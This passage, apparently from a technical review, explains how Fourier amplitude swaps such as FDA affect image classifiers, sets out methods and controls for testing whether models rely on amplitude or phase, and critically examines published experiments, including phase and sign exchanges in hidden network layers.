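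The amplitudes in the matched set could not help with the label, but their natural fall-off with frequency made the phases easier to learn from, so learning took longer when the amplitudes were flat. Ricci and colleagues propose that training first finds the few strong waves that dominate the patches, and then finds the informative phase among them. In their simplified model of a single artificial neuron, the number of examples needed with flat amplitudes grows roughly as the cube of the number of pixels, so twice the pixels need about eight times the examples. With naturally falling amplitudes, it grows almost in proportion to the number of pixels. They prove the cubic result, while the other is a conjecture supported by calculation. A network that learns badly from images with flattened amplitudes may therefore have trouble learning from the phases, so its poor performance is only weak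 evidence that the class information was in the amplitudes.

The same ordering appeared in larger networks. Ricci and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes. It started learning later when they flattened the images' amplitudes, and earlier when all the images shared the same natural amplitudes. They found the same ordering on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

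In a separate experiment, Ricci and colleagues took networks training on unaltered cotton and lace and tested them at intervals on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been exchanged between the classes. Early in training, the networks did about equally well on both sets, so they were separating the classes by amplitude and ignoring phase. Later they did worse on the exchanged patches than on the ordinary ones, so phase was by then influencing their answers. For these two materials, then, the amplitude and phase spectra each carry useful information, and a network's reliance on each can change during training.

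Some of the phase information may have come from shading instead of weave. In a pattern that wraps around its borders and has no preferred position, every phase is equally likely. The phases of the lowest horizontal wave in the cotton patches were unevenly distributed, which a gradual change in brightness from one side of a patch to the other would produce. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels also hold little detail compared with the photographs most classifiers receive.

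### What a small window reaches

All of this concerns the whole amplitude spectrum, while FDA usually replaces only a small block around the DC term. The effect of a small block is easiest to see by subtracting the source image from the swapped one:

$$I_{\text{new}}(x,y)-I_{\text{source}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{window}}\bigl(A_{\text{donor}}-A_{\text{source}}\bigr)\cos\!\left(2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{W}+\frac{vy}{H}\right)+\varphi_{\text{source}}\right)$$

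The difference between the swapped image and the source contains only waves from inside the window. In a 224-pixel image with a window half-width of 11 cycles, the shortest horizontal or vertical wave in the difference is about 20 pixels long. The swap therefore adds a smooth pattern of lighter, darker and tinted areas to the photograph. Hairs two or three pixels wide are made up of much shorter waves, which the swap leaves exactly unchanged before clipping.

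Within the window, the DC term sets the average colour. The next few waves carry changes in lighting across the scene and the contrast between large areas such as sky and ground. Towards 20 cycles per image, the waves are about 11 pixels long and begin to affect the contrast of an ear or a leg against its background. Bold markings can fall inside the window too. A giraffe whose patches repeat every 30 pixels has much of its pattern near 7 cycles per image, so a swap with a half-width of 11 changes the pattern's strength. The same animal photographed from further away would keep its pattern intact.

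A small window can still make a picture look very different, because natural images have most of their contrast at low frequencies. In an idealised 224-pixel image whose amplitudes fall exactly as one over the frequency, a window with a half-width of 2 cycles covers 0.05 per cent of the coefficients but about 28 per cent of the variance in brightness. Half-widths of 11 and 20 cycles cover about 57 and 68 per cent. The swap can therefore replace the amplitudes that account for more than half of the variance without altering the picture's fine surface detail.

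Measurements on street scenes fit this description. Liu and colleagues split the amplitude spectra of 512-pixel images into 25 frequency bands. They compared clear scenes with foggy versions of the same scenes, and clear daytime scenes with scenes at rainy dusk and rainy night. Most of the energy and most of the differences between conditions lay in the lowest bands, and the differences at high frequencies were negligible. This is a good reason to use a small window to imitate another camera or another kind of weather. It does not show that fine detail is the same in both conditions, because the comparison uses each band's share of the total. A band that holds 1 per cent of the total could lose half its strength without the loss being noticeable.

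Therefore, if a small-window swap doesn't change a model's predictions, the model tolerates changes in colour, lighting and broad contrast. It might still identify every cat by its fur, because the fur is visible before and after the swap. Liu and colleagues associate texture with high frequencies. That description fits this swap better than one that associates texture with amplitude as a whole.

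### Class information in the amplitudes

A donor's amplitudes probably have some bearing on what a scene shows, although the equation also implies that they have none. A street of tall buildings is full of vertical edges, which strengthen the waves that vary from left to right, and an open beach has a horizon, which strengthens the waves that vary from top to bottom. *Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity*, a study of how people categorise natural images, cites work showing that power spectra (squared amplitudes) are informative about scene category. The classifier of emotional scenes in *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, which used only amplitude spectra, is a measured example of this.

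*Spatially Pooled Contrast Responses Predict Neural and Perceptual Similarity* acknowledges that viewers may not use information just because an image contains it. They do not necessarily need it either. In *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011) gave photographs the same Fourier amplitude spectrum and trained a rhesus macaque to pick out those containing an animal by moving its eyes. The monkey chose correctly in 67.5 per cent of trials with new images, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is only one monkey, but it shows that a visual system can do the task without amplitude differences.

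Catal and colleagues added small trainable modules to CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions. Mean accuracy over five sets of aerial and satellite images was 82.36 per cent with modules that read only amplitudes, and 84.28 per cent with modules that learned from phase first and amplitude second. These figures are not a direct comparison of the amplitude and phase spectra. CLIP itself still received the whole picture in both cases, so 82.36 per cent does not measure how well amplitudes alone identify a scene. The version with phase also trained for twice as many passes through the data, which may account for some of the gap.

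Work on adapting classifiers offers more relevant evidence, since it uses the FDA swap itself. Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues, in *CAFT*, object to random donors because lighting, background and other aspects of style differ between classes as well as between collections. They also say that swapped images lose some of the features that distinguish classes, which they put down to artefacts. Their class-aware frequency transform works as follows:

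1. Train a classifier on the labelled source images.
2. Use it to guess the classes of the unlabelled target images, and keep only the confident guesses.
3. For each source image, pick a donor that the classifier assigned to the same class, and swap the low-frequency amplitudes with a β of 0.04 or 0.08.
4. Train on the swapped and the original source images together, so that the originals make up for whatever the swap has lost.

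In two tests with photographs of office objects, Kumar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the donor. Random donors gave the lowest accuracy, donors matched by guessed class did better, and donors matched by true class did best. Matching may have helped because low-frequency amplitudes carry class information as well as style. It could also have helped by preserving image quality. Two photographs of bicycles probably have more similar amplitudes than a bicycle and a mug, so a matched swap changes the image less and leaves fewer artefacts. The comparison cannot separate a loss of class information from a loss of image quality.

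The benefit over using no swap was small and uneven. With one adaptation method, the class-aware transform raised average accuracy from 67.6 to 68.4 per cent on 65 household and office categories, but lowered it from 88.4 to 88.0 per cent on the 31 office categories. With two other methods, it raised accuracy on office objects by 1.0 and 1.7 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues list the remaining loss of class-discriminative features among the limitations of their method.

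Feng and Ge reached a similar design for a harder task, in which some of the unlabelled images belong to classes that are new to the model. They wait until the model has processed enough examples of each class, then swap low-frequency amplitudes only between images that it confidently assigns to the same class. They found that adding FDA with random donors to an existing method could hinder learning on images from the unfamiliar source. They suggest that such swaps may distort structure or meaning in unlabelled images, where no label can correct the error.

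A reliance test should record the donor image's class as well as its amplitudes, because a swap that changes a model's answer may have removed a cue to the correct class, added a cue to the donor's class, or only damaged the image.

### Four interventions compared

Unlike the small-window swap, a full amplitude swap gives the source the donor's entire autocorrelation. The source's phases still determine where its edges and hairs appear, so irregular fur tends to survive. But if the donor has a few very strong waves, as woven cloth does, its pattern can appear across the picture.

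A high-frequency swap is the reverse of FDA. It keeps the source's amplitudes inside the window and takes the donor's outside it. Because the phases still come from the source, the swap mainly changes how strong the fine detail is at each scale and in each direction. A smooth donor softens a cat's fur and a gravel donor roughens it, but neither replaces the hairs with its own surface. Phase randomisation does the opposite of all three swaps, keeping the amplitudes and destroying the layout.

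| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Small-window swap | Average colour, gradual lighting, contrast between large areas, strength of coarse markings | All phases, and all detail finer than the window, such as fur or a fine weave |
| Full amplitude swap | All pairwise statistics, including average colour, contrast at every scale and dominant directions; a very regular donor pattern may appear | All phases, and with them most edges, the layout of parts and much irregular texture |
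| Phase randomisation | Position of every edge and part, so outlines, objects and macro-textures such as brickwork disappear | All amplitudes, and with them average colour, overall contrast and micro-textures such as sand; colour relations too, if all channels receive the same random angles |
| High-frequency swap | Strength and dominant direction of fine detail, seen as sharpness or graininess | All phases, average colour, gradual lighting, broad contrast and the layout of most fine detail |

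## How to test a trained model with swapped images

A trained classifier may be less accurate on swapped images because the swap added a cue to the donor's class, removed a cue to the source's class or only damaged the picture. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes, so the test needs controls and several scores.

### Hypothesis, donors and windows

A useful hypothesis specifies a range of frequencies and a result that would be evidence against it. For example, if a classifier uses amplitudes up to 11 cycles per image as evidence of class, it should assign swapped images to the donor's class more often than chance. A weaker hypothesis, that the classifier needs the source's own amplitudes in that range, predicts only that accuracy will fall more with donors from other classes than with donors from the same class. Testing whether the classifier tolerates such changes requires setting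 a margin for the fall in accuracy in advance, such as two percentage points, because a small test can miss a real fall. A small window leaves fine texture in place, so it is not suitable for testing the hypothesis that the classifier relies on texture.

Each source image should have the same number of same-class and different-class donors, all from outside the training set. The tester draws the different-class donors evenly from the other classes and reuses the same pairs for every window size and model, because otherwise a difference between two models could come from their donors. Near-duplicates of the source make poor same-class donors because the swap would change almost nothing.

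Very fine classes are a problem in a swap test. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so a "different-class" donor for a terrier may be another terrier. To compare networks with people, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues grouped ImageNet labels into 16 everyday categories in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They summed each network's probabilities within each category and took the category with the highest sum as the network's answer. The same grouping suits a swap test.

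Different-class donors also tend to alter the image more, which makes the comparison with same-class donors unfair. The size of the change is easy to compute. For one colour channel, before clipping, its energy is

$$E=\sum_{x,\,y}\bigl(I_{\text{new}}-I_{\text{source}}\bigr)^2=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{window}}\bigl(A_{\text{donor}}-A_{\text{source}}\bigr)^2$$

and the total is the sum over the three channels. Choosing same-class and different-class donors with similar values of *E* for each source removes much of the unfairness.

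For 224-pixel images, it is reasonable to fix these windows in advance and report results for all of them: the DC term alone, half-widths of 2, 5, 11 and 20 cycles, and a full amplitude swap. Swapping the DC term alone shows how much of the effect comes from average colour, and the full swap allows a comparison with published results. Because each window contains the smaller ones, a drop in accuracy that appears only between 11 and 20 cycles may depend on the inner amplitudes having changed too. Swapping just the ring from 12 to 20 cycles tests the outer amplitudes separately.

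### Scoring the answers

Four scores cover most of what a classifier can do with a swapped image:

| Score | Share of swapped images for which |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the source label | the answer is the source's class |
| Prediction-flip rate | the answer differs from the model's answer to the unswapped source |
| Donor-following rate | the answer is the donor's class |
| Neither-class share | the answer is some other class |

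With different-class donors, the accuracy, the donor-following rate and the neither-class share add up to 100 per cent. Yıldırım uses the same three categories but calls them follow-phase, follow-magnitude and other. With same-class donors, the donor-following rate equals the accuracy, because the donor and source share a class.

The flip rate overlaps with the other scores, but it also catches changes that accuracy misses. If 12 right answers in 100 become wrong and 2 wrong answers become right, accuracy falls by 10 points, although at least 14 answers have changed. If a swap corrects as many answers as it spoils, accuracy stays the same, and only the flip rate shows that the model's answers changed.

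A model that misclassifies the donor's own photograph is unlikely to recognise its class from the amplitudes, so the tester should also calculate the donor-following rate using only the donors that the model classifies correctly. It also helps to record the model's probabilities, because the donor's class could rise from 1 to 30 per cent without becoming the top answer, and none of the four scores would reflect the change.

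For segmentation, the tester can instead compute mIoU against the source's labels and count the pixels whose predicted class changes. To check whether predictions follow the donor, the tester can measure whether classes common in the donor, such as sky, cover more of the predicted picture after the swap. Comparing each pixel with the donor's label at the same position would make little sense, because amplitudes don't encode where objects are.

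### Controls

**Transform and inverse without a swap.** This control runs each source through the whole program but keeps its own amplitudes. The model should be as accurate as it is on the original files, and almost none of its answers should change. The control images need the same rounding, clipping and file format as the swapped ones. File format can affect accuracy. In a test with low-contrast pictures, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did better on average with PNG files, which lose only what rounding removes, than with compressed JPEG files.

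A donor image from the same class replaces the original image's amplitudes with others typical of the correct class. If accuracy falls, the fall is mostly due to altering the image, but it can also reflect lost information, because two photographs of cats may have quite different amplitudes.

**Different-class donors** replace amplitudes typical of the source image's class with amplitudes typical of another class. If accuracy falls further than it does with same-class donors that change the image by a similar amount, the extra fall is the part most likely to involve class information.

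The **equal-energy control** changes the source by the same energy *E* as the swap, but in a pattern unrelated to the donor. One way to build it is to subtract the source from the swapped image, take the Fourier transform of the difference, add random angles to its phases, invert the transform and add the result to the source. Mirrored pairs of frequencies need opposite angles, and all three colour channels need the same angles to avoid false colours. The DC term gets a random sign so that the control does not always copy the donor's average colour.

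The control should match the swap's energy at each frequency as well as in total, and this procedure ensures that it does before clipping. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) showed why this matters in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* by adding single waves of fixed energy to small photographs. A network with standard training performed well with the lowest-frequency waves, but its error rate exceeded 80 per cent with high-frequency ones. A control made of ordinary pixel noise would contain many high frequencies, so it could look far more harmful than a low-frequency swap of the same energy.

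The equal-energy control can still damage an image more than the swap does. In the four-pixel example, swapping turned the source (4, 2, 0, 2) into (9, 5, 1, 5), a difference of (5, 3, 1, 3) with an energy of 44. Shifting the first harmonic of that difference by half a turn gives (1, 3, 5, 3), which also has an energy of 44. Adding this to the source gives a blank row, (5, 5, 5, 5), because the shifted harmonic cancels the source's wave, which the swap had strengthened.

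The control is therefore most informative when it leaves accuracy intact. If accuracy then falls after the swap, the size of the change cannot explain the fall. If accuracy falls under both the control and the swap, the cause may be the size of the change or the phases that the control disturbed. Repeating the control with several random draws of the angles per image shows how much the result depends on them.

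**Baseline for donor matches.** Some of the model's answers match the donor's label by chance. To measure this, the tester runs the model on each source image before the swap and counts how often its answer matches the labels of the donors assigned to that image. A donor-following rate means little unless it exceeds this baseline.

Even this baseline can be too low, because networks often give the same few labels when images are damaged. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong noise "bottle", and labelled images with scrambled phases "dog" or "bird". If 40 per cent of a tester's donors are bottles and the swap makes a model label every image "bottle", the donor-following rate would be close to 40 per cent even if the model did not use the donor's amplitudes. With donors drawn evenly from 16 classes, the rate would be about 6 per cent.

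Drawing donors evenly solves most of this problem. The tester can also score the swapped images against shuffled donor labels, leaving out each source's own class. The rate of matches with these shuffled labels is a better baseline than the rate on unswapped images alone, because it includes the extra errors the swap causes and any classes the swap makes the model predict too often.

### Several donors per source

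Testing a source image with only one donor can give a misleading result, because that donor may be very dark or have one strong wave. Using several donors averages out such accidents and shows whether the model fails on the source with every donor or only with one. Five donors don't give five independent observations, though, because the results also depend on the source. The model may succeed on a sharp, centred photograph of a cat with all five donors and fail on a blurred one with all five.

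The uncertainty estimate should be based on the variation between source images. The tester averages the score over each source's donors, then resamples the sources many times with replacement and averages each resample. The middle 95 per cent of these averages gives a confidence interval. To compare two conditions, such as same-class and different-class donors, the tester takes the difference within each source before resampling.

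Ignoring the grouping makes the result look too precise. If each source has *K* donors and the results for one source have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is larger than for independent results by a factor of

$$1+(K-1)\rho$$

For example, 1,000 sources with five donors each give 5,000 answers. At 66 per cent accuracy, treating all 5,000 as independent gives an interval of about ±1.3 points. If *ρ* is 0.6, the factor is 3.4 and the interval should be about ±2.4 points. Using the same few donors for many sources also makes the answers dependent, so the tester should use many donors or resample the donors as well. These intervals describe one trained network, so a claim about a type of network needs several copies trained from different random starts.

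### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers. It tests a 20-class classifier on 1,000 source images, each paired with several donors of both kinds, at one window size. The middle column gives the example's results, and the right-hand column gives different results that would support the opposite reading.

| Invented result | Points to disruption | Points to amplitude as class evidence |
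|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unswapped | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy, transform and inverse only | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy, same-class donors | 73% | 76% |
| Accuracy, different-class donors | 66% | 60% |
| Donor-following rate | 2% | 12% |
| Neither class, different-class donors | 32% | 28% |
| Accuracy, equal-energy change | 67% | 75% |
| Donor label's rate, unswapped | 1.3% | 1.3% |

In the middle column, accuracy on the plain reconstruction matches accuracy on the original, so the transform itself doesn't reduce it. Same-class donors lower accuracy by 3 points, and different-class donors lower it by 10. If the classifier had used the donor's amplitudes as evidence of class, it should have answered with the donor's class in many of the new errors, but only 2 per cent of all answers were the donor's class.

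Chance explains nearly all of the 2 per cent of swapped images that are assigned to the donor's class. The classifier is wrong on 34 per cent of swapped images, and spreading those errors evenly over the 19 wrong classes would put 1.8 per cent in each. On unswapped images it is wrong 24 per cent of the time, which gives 1.3 per cent per class.

The 7-point gap between same-class and different-class donors may arise because the classifier lost amplitudes that helped it recognise the source's class, or because the different-class donors damaged the image more. The equal-energy change lowers accuracy to 67 per cent, nearly as far as the swap does, which favours damage as the explanation. If that control had left accuracy at 75 per cent while donor-following stayed at 2 per cent, the loss of useful source amplitudes would have been the better explanation.

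In the right-hand column, 40 per cent of the answers are wrong. If these errors were spread evenly across the other classes, the donor's class would get 2.1 per cent, but it gets 12 per cent. General damage to the image cannot explain this result, because same-class donors do no harm and a change of equal energy does very little. As a further check, a tester could keep the source image and replace the donor with an image from a third class. If the classifier uses the donor's amplitudes, its answers should shift to the third class. Yıldırım applied this kind of donor replacement inside networks.

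### What published tests have found

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have used the small-window swap purely to probe a trained model. The nearest precedent is from Zakazov and colleagues, who applied small windows to brain scans fed to fixed networks, but did so to restore accuracy. Most of the direct evidence on how much models rely on amplitude comes from swaps of the full spectrum. These swaps also change the amplitudes of fine detail, so their results don't carry over to a small window.

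Chen and colleagues made the best-known claim. They concluded that convolutional networks rely too much on amplitude, whereas people rely more on phase. Their main illustration combined the phases of a photograph of a revolver with the amplitudes of an image of a jigsaw puzzle. A network labelled the result "jigsaw puzzle", although the revolver was still visible. They also showed four selected pairs of small images, some from a dataset the network had not trained on. When they swapped the amplitudes within a pair, the network's two answers swapped too.

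These examples show that a network can follow the amplitude donor, but not how often it does, because Chen and colleagues don't report a rate over a random sample of pairs. They also didn't test people, relying instead on earlier research and on what a reader can see in the pictures.

For their quantitative experiment, they built versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by combining four kinds of amplitude spectrum with four kinds of phase spectrum. Each spectrum was either full or limited to low, middle or high frequencies. They trained a ResNet-18 network on each combination and reported that accuracy varied more with the amplitudes than with the phases. Because every network trained on the altered images, the experiment did not test what a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on.

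Chen and colleagues also linked the networks' reliance on amplitude to high frequencies in particular. FDA's usual windows don't change those frequencies, so even if their claim is right, it gives no reason to expect a small-window swap to change a classifier's answers.

Later papers have stated the claim more strongly than the evidence allows. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, describe the revolver and jigsaw image and infer that the predictions of convolutional networks are "generally determined by the amplitude spectrum", but one image cannot support a claim about networks in general. In 2026, Catal and colleagues still wrote that such networks depend disproportionately on amplitude.

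Yıldırım used a much larger sample, randomly forming 2,488 pairs of different classes from 5,000 ImageNet photographs in 100 classes. Exchanging the full spectra both ways within each pair gave 4,976 hybrids. Two small networks trained for the study chose the phase donor's class for only about 14 per cent of the hybrids made from raw pixels. The same networks classified about 78 per cent of the original photographs correctly, and chance was 1 per cent.

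In FDA terms, the phase donor is the source, so accuracy on the source label fell from 78 to 14 per cent. This appears to agree with Chen and colleagues, but the text of Yıldırım's paper does not give the share of these pixel hybrids that received the amplitude donor's class. If most of the other 86 per cent did, the networks followed amplitude, but if most received neither class, the full swap mainly made the images unrecognisable to the networks.

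An older experiment with people and networks is harder to reconcile with a strong reliance on amplitude. Geirhos and colleagues gave every greyscale test image the average amplitude spectrum of the whole set, which removed the differences in amplitude between images. Six people each judged 1,120 images, half of them altered, seeing each for a fifth of a second. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified images altered in the same way. People did only slightly better than the networks.

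If networks depended almost entirely on amplitude and people hardly at all, they should have performed very differently under this treatment. Clipping affected 0.013 per cent of the pixels, so it is unlikely to have influenced the result. However, the average spectrum is smoother than any single donor's and probably leaves fewer artefacts than a swap. The experiment also has no donor class, so it tests only whether the networks needed each image's own amplitudes.

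*Phase Matching for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2023) is another possible source for claims about what networks rely on. It introduces a training method called PhaMa and includes experiments on separate Fourier components. The researchers rebuilt images with either all phases or all amplitudes set to a constant. Like Oppenheim and Lim, they found that only the images that kept their phases still showed contours.

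They then compared the phase-only images with the output of two standard edge detectors. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the similarity was 0.89 for the Laplacian detector and 0.81 for the Sobel detector. The two detectors' outputs had a similarity of 0.87 to each other, so a phase-only image resembles an edge map about as closely as one edge map resembles another. They did not test a trained classifier on these images, so the experiment gives no accuracy or donor-following rate.

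Hu and colleagues also compared amplitude statistics across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using 1,500 images of each kind. Cartoons and sketches differed clearly from the other two. They call one statistic the centroid frequency, but the printed formula averages the amplitudes, weighted by their squares, and contains no frequencies. The DC term would usually dominate such an average, so the difference may largely reflect how bright the pictures are (a sketch, for example, may be mostly white paper). From these statistics and the rebuilt images, they argue that an image's category depends only on its phases. Finding out whether classifiers also depend only on phases would require testing trained models.

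### Unfamiliar images

The main threat to a reliance test is that swapped images look unlike anything in the training set. Their colour tints and faint blotches may lower the accuracy of a network that did not rely on the original amplitudes.

Geirhos and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They trained networks on eight kinds of altered images, leaving out either uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Training on a similar-looking noise hardly helped, as accuracy on the missing kind was only 11 to 14 per cent, compared with a chance level of 6 per cent. A network of the same design that had trained on the missing noise scored above 70 per cent. The noisy images therefore still contained enough information to identify the objects, but the other networks had not learned to use it.

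A fall in accuracy after a swap does not by itself show that the network relies on amplitude, because the swapped images also differ from its training images. Same-class donors and the equal-energy change estimate how much of the fall comes from this unfamiliarity, but neither reproduces the exact artefacts of a different-class swap. If most of the wrong answers fall into two or three classes whatever the donor, the network is probably defaulting to those classes. If the wrong answers change with the donor's class, the donor's amplitudes are influencing the output.

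Comparisons between models need care, because a network trained with random changes of colour and contrast has already seen images somewhat like the swapped ones and may keep its accuracy for that reason. Retraining the tested network on swapped images would make them familiar, but the test would then be measuring a different network from the original.

### Redundant cues

If accuracy stays the same after a swap, the model may still use low-frequency amplitudes, because other cues can be enough for the right answer. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence and answers "cat" when the total exceeds 2. A photograph gives it 3 points for fur and 2 for typical colour and contrast. Swapping the amplitudes removes the 2 points for colour and contrast, but the answer doesn't change because the 3 points for fur are enough.

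Weakening the other cue can reveal this. If blurring reduces the fur evidence from 3 points to 1, the blurred photograph still has 3 points in total, so the answer is still "cat". Blurring and swapping together leave 1 point, and the answer changes. A tester can compare four versions of each source: original, swapped, blurred, and both blurred and swapped. If swapping reduces accuracy much more on blurred images than on sharp ones, the low-frequency amplitudes may be a backup cue. This comparison also needs the same-class and equal-energy controls, because a blurred and swapped image is even less familiar than a swapped one.

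A model may not rely on the most informative cue. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports on models trained on images whose class depends more on texture than on object shape. These models based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, although higher frequencies predicted the class better. When the researchers removed the low frequencies from both the training and test images, the newly trained models relied on higher frequencies and accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent. A small-window swap might have a large effect on the original models and almost none on the new ones, even though both learned the same task.

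## How to run the swap inside a network

Swapping amplitudes or phases between input images can show that a classifier's prediction depends on them, but not where in the network that dependence arises. The network computes its prediction in layers, each of which turns one array of numbers, called hidden features, into the next. To locate the dependence, a tester can pause the computation at a chosen layer, swap part of the features between two images, and then run the remaining layers.

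Testing only one layer can give misleading results. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pictures that differed in a single cue, such as the land or water behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue. In early layers this removed much of the cue's effect on the prediction, but in late layers it removed little. By then, the differences between the two sets of features had spread beyond the cue's location. If a replacement has no effect in a late layer, the information may have moved elsewhere in the network.

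### Phase in hidden features

In a preprint of June 2026, Yıldırım applied Oppenheim and Lim's exchange to hidden features. The experiment used the same 2,488 pairs of photographs as Yıldırım's test on raw pixels and made two hybrids from each pair at every layer tested. A hybrid combines the magnitudes of photograph A's features with the phases of B's:

$$\tilde h_A=|h_A|\,\phi(h_B)$$

Here |*h*| is the magnitude of a feature and *φ*(*h*) is its phase. The network's remaining layers process the hybrid features, and the prediction matches the class of the magnitude donor A, the class of the phase donor B, or neither.

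Yıldırım uses "phase" for three things. If a network computes with complex numbers, the phase of a feature is its angle, so combining the length of 3 + 4*j* with the angle of 2*j* gives 5*j*. Most networks use real numbers, and a real number's only phase is its sign. If A produces the features (3, −1, 2) and B produces (−4, 5, 1), the hybrid with A's magnitudes and B's signs is (−3, 1, 2). Real features also form a grid for each channel, like a small greyscale image. A tester can take the Fourier transform of this grid and exchange its phases as with pixels. Yıldırım calls this third kind spatial-spectral phase.

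Only spatial-spectral phase involves spatial frequency. In a swap of signs or complex angles, the magnitude is the strength of one feature at one place, not a Fourier amplitude, so the result is not direct evidence about low or high frequencies.

Yıldırım tested four networks. PRISM2D computes with complex numbers, and GFNet mixes information across the image by multiplying Fourier coefficients by learned weights. Yıldırım trained both on 100 ImageNet classes, with about 7 million parameters each. The other two, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, are larger public models trained on all 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and combines information across them. Yıldırım used only their scores for the same 100 classes.

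### Which donor the predictions follow

In the last block (group of layers) of each network, most predictions followed the image that supplied the phases or signs. The right-hand column shows the results when Yıldırım kept each image's own phases or signs but replaced its magnitudes with the average magnitudes of its batch, the group of images processed together.

| Network | What the hybrid takes from B | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Predictions following B, last block | Accuracy with batch-mean magnitudes |
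|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Signs | about 93% | 91% | above 90% |
| ResNet-50 | Signs, before the block's final ReLU | about 93% | 88% | near chance (1%) |
| PRISM2D | Complex angles | about 78% | 76% | near 78% |
| GFNet | Signs | about 78% | 75% | near 78% |

If a hybrid worked exactly like photograph B, the network's predictions would follow B as often as it classifies ordinary photographs correctly. All four rates are close to that ceiling. The networks differ more in how early the effect appears. ViT-B/16's predictions follow the sign donor from its first block. By layer 2, 76 per cent of PRISM2D's predictions follow the sign donor and fewer than 1 per cent follow the magnitude donor. ResNet-50 stays near chance until its last few blocks.

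Randomising the phases while keeping the magnitudes cut accuracy to about 2 per cent. Together with the batch-mean results, this suggests that the networks other than ResNet-50 need an image's own phases or signs but not its own magnitudes. They may still need a typical pattern of strong and weak features. Yıldırım's introduction reports that setting every magnitude to one also reduced accuracy to chance, but the text gives no figure for this test and is inconsistent about whether the test preserves phase.

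PRISM2D's result also partly reflects its design. It adapts PRISM, a model described in *Language as a Wave Phenomenon* (2025), whose activation function changes the length of each complex number but keeps its angle, or phase. Because the network was built to preserve phase, its result is weak evidence that networks in general come to depend on phase.

Yıldırım also kept A's magnitudes and replaced B with a third photograph, C. In PRISM2D, 76.4 per cent of predictions at layer 2 and 84.3 per cent at layer 9 matched C's class, and under 3 per cent matched B's. In GFNet, 74.5 per cent matched C's class, but 12.0 per cent still matched B's. These hybrids contain nothing from B, so one would expect a rate near 1 per cent. Yıldırım does not explain the excess.

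A more serious difficulty comes from the geometry of the exchange. Multiplying a number by its own sign gives its size, so the cosine similarity between the hybrid and the sign donor is

$$\cos(\tilde h_A,h_B)=\frac{\sum_i |h_{A,i}|\,|h_{B,i}|}{\lVert h_A\rVert\,\lVert h_B\rVert}=\cos(|h_A|,|h_B|)$$

Yıldırım derives this identity and shows that it holds for all three kinds of phase. Since magnitudes are never negative, the cosine between a hybrid and its phase donor is high even when the two source images are unrelated. For two independent sets of normally distributed values with a mean of zero, it is about 0.64 if signs are exchanged and 0.79 if complex angles are exchanged, while the hybrid's cosine with the magnitude donor is close to zero. Yıldırım measured cosines of 0.7 to 0.8 between hybrids and their phase donors.

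Yıldırım considers the high cosine harmless because the evidence is the predicted class. But near the end of a network, little more than a linear classifier remains, and it would usually predict the class of the donor that the hybrid resembles more. This could happen even if training had given signs no special role. One could test this by rotating the feature vectors at random, exchanging signs, and rotating back. If the predictions matched the sign donor's class just as often, the signs of the network's own features would not be special. The more informative result is that the effect appears at such different depths, which the geometry does not explain.

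### How the choice of site can hide an effect

Exchanging the signs of ResNet-50's features between blocks changed almost nothing, so the network at first seemed to be an exception. But each block ends with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, leaving no opposite signs to exchange. When Yıldırım exchanged the signs just before the ReLU, the late blocks followed the sign donor in up to 88 per cent of cases.

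For example, if A has the features (2, −3, 1) and B has (−1, 4, 2), exchanging signs before the ReLU gives (−2, 3, 1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 3, 1). The first feature is now off and the second is on, as in B. After the ReLU, A's features are (2, 0, 1), and exchanging signs at that point leaves them unchanged if the code counts zero as positive. Many numerical libraries give zero a sign of 0, so the exchange switches off any feature that is off in B. A tester should check which convention the code uses.

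The ReLU also explains ResNet-50's collapse with batch-mean magnitudes. If all signs are positive, replacing each image's magnitudes with the batch average makes the features identical across the batch, and no classifier could tell the images apart. The collapse therefore does not show that ResNet-50 depends on magnitude in a way the other networks do not.

A similar problem arises at the end of the network. ResNet-50 finishes with global average pooling, which reduces each channel's grid to its mean, and computes the class from these means alone. The mean is the DC term divided by the number of grid positions. When Yıldırım exchanged only the DC terms just before pooling, 93 per cent of predictions followed the donor. This had to happen, because the classifier received exactly the numbers the donor's photograph would have produced, and 93 per cent is its usual accuracy. The DC exchange had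 no effect when made before the last few blocks, which is more informative because it suggests that class information moves into the channel means late.

The DC exchange also moved an amplitude, because the DC term of a grid without negative values has a phase of zero, and exchanging only the phases of two such terms would change nothing. ResNet-50's prediction therefore depends entirely on the DC amplitudes of its channels just before pooling. In a photograph, the DC terms set only the average colour, but in a late layer they measure how strongly each learned feature is present.

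This also affects the spatial-spectral results. Swapping those phases made ResNet-50 predict the phase donor's class in about 70 per cent of cases near block 2, and less often in later blocks. Immediately before pooling, the swap cannot affect the prediction because it leaves the channel means unchanged. ViT-B/16 shows a similar late drop. It computes the class from one extra vector, the class token, but Yıldırım's spatial-spectral swap altered only the image-patch vectors. By the late layers, the class token already contains the information needed for the prediction.

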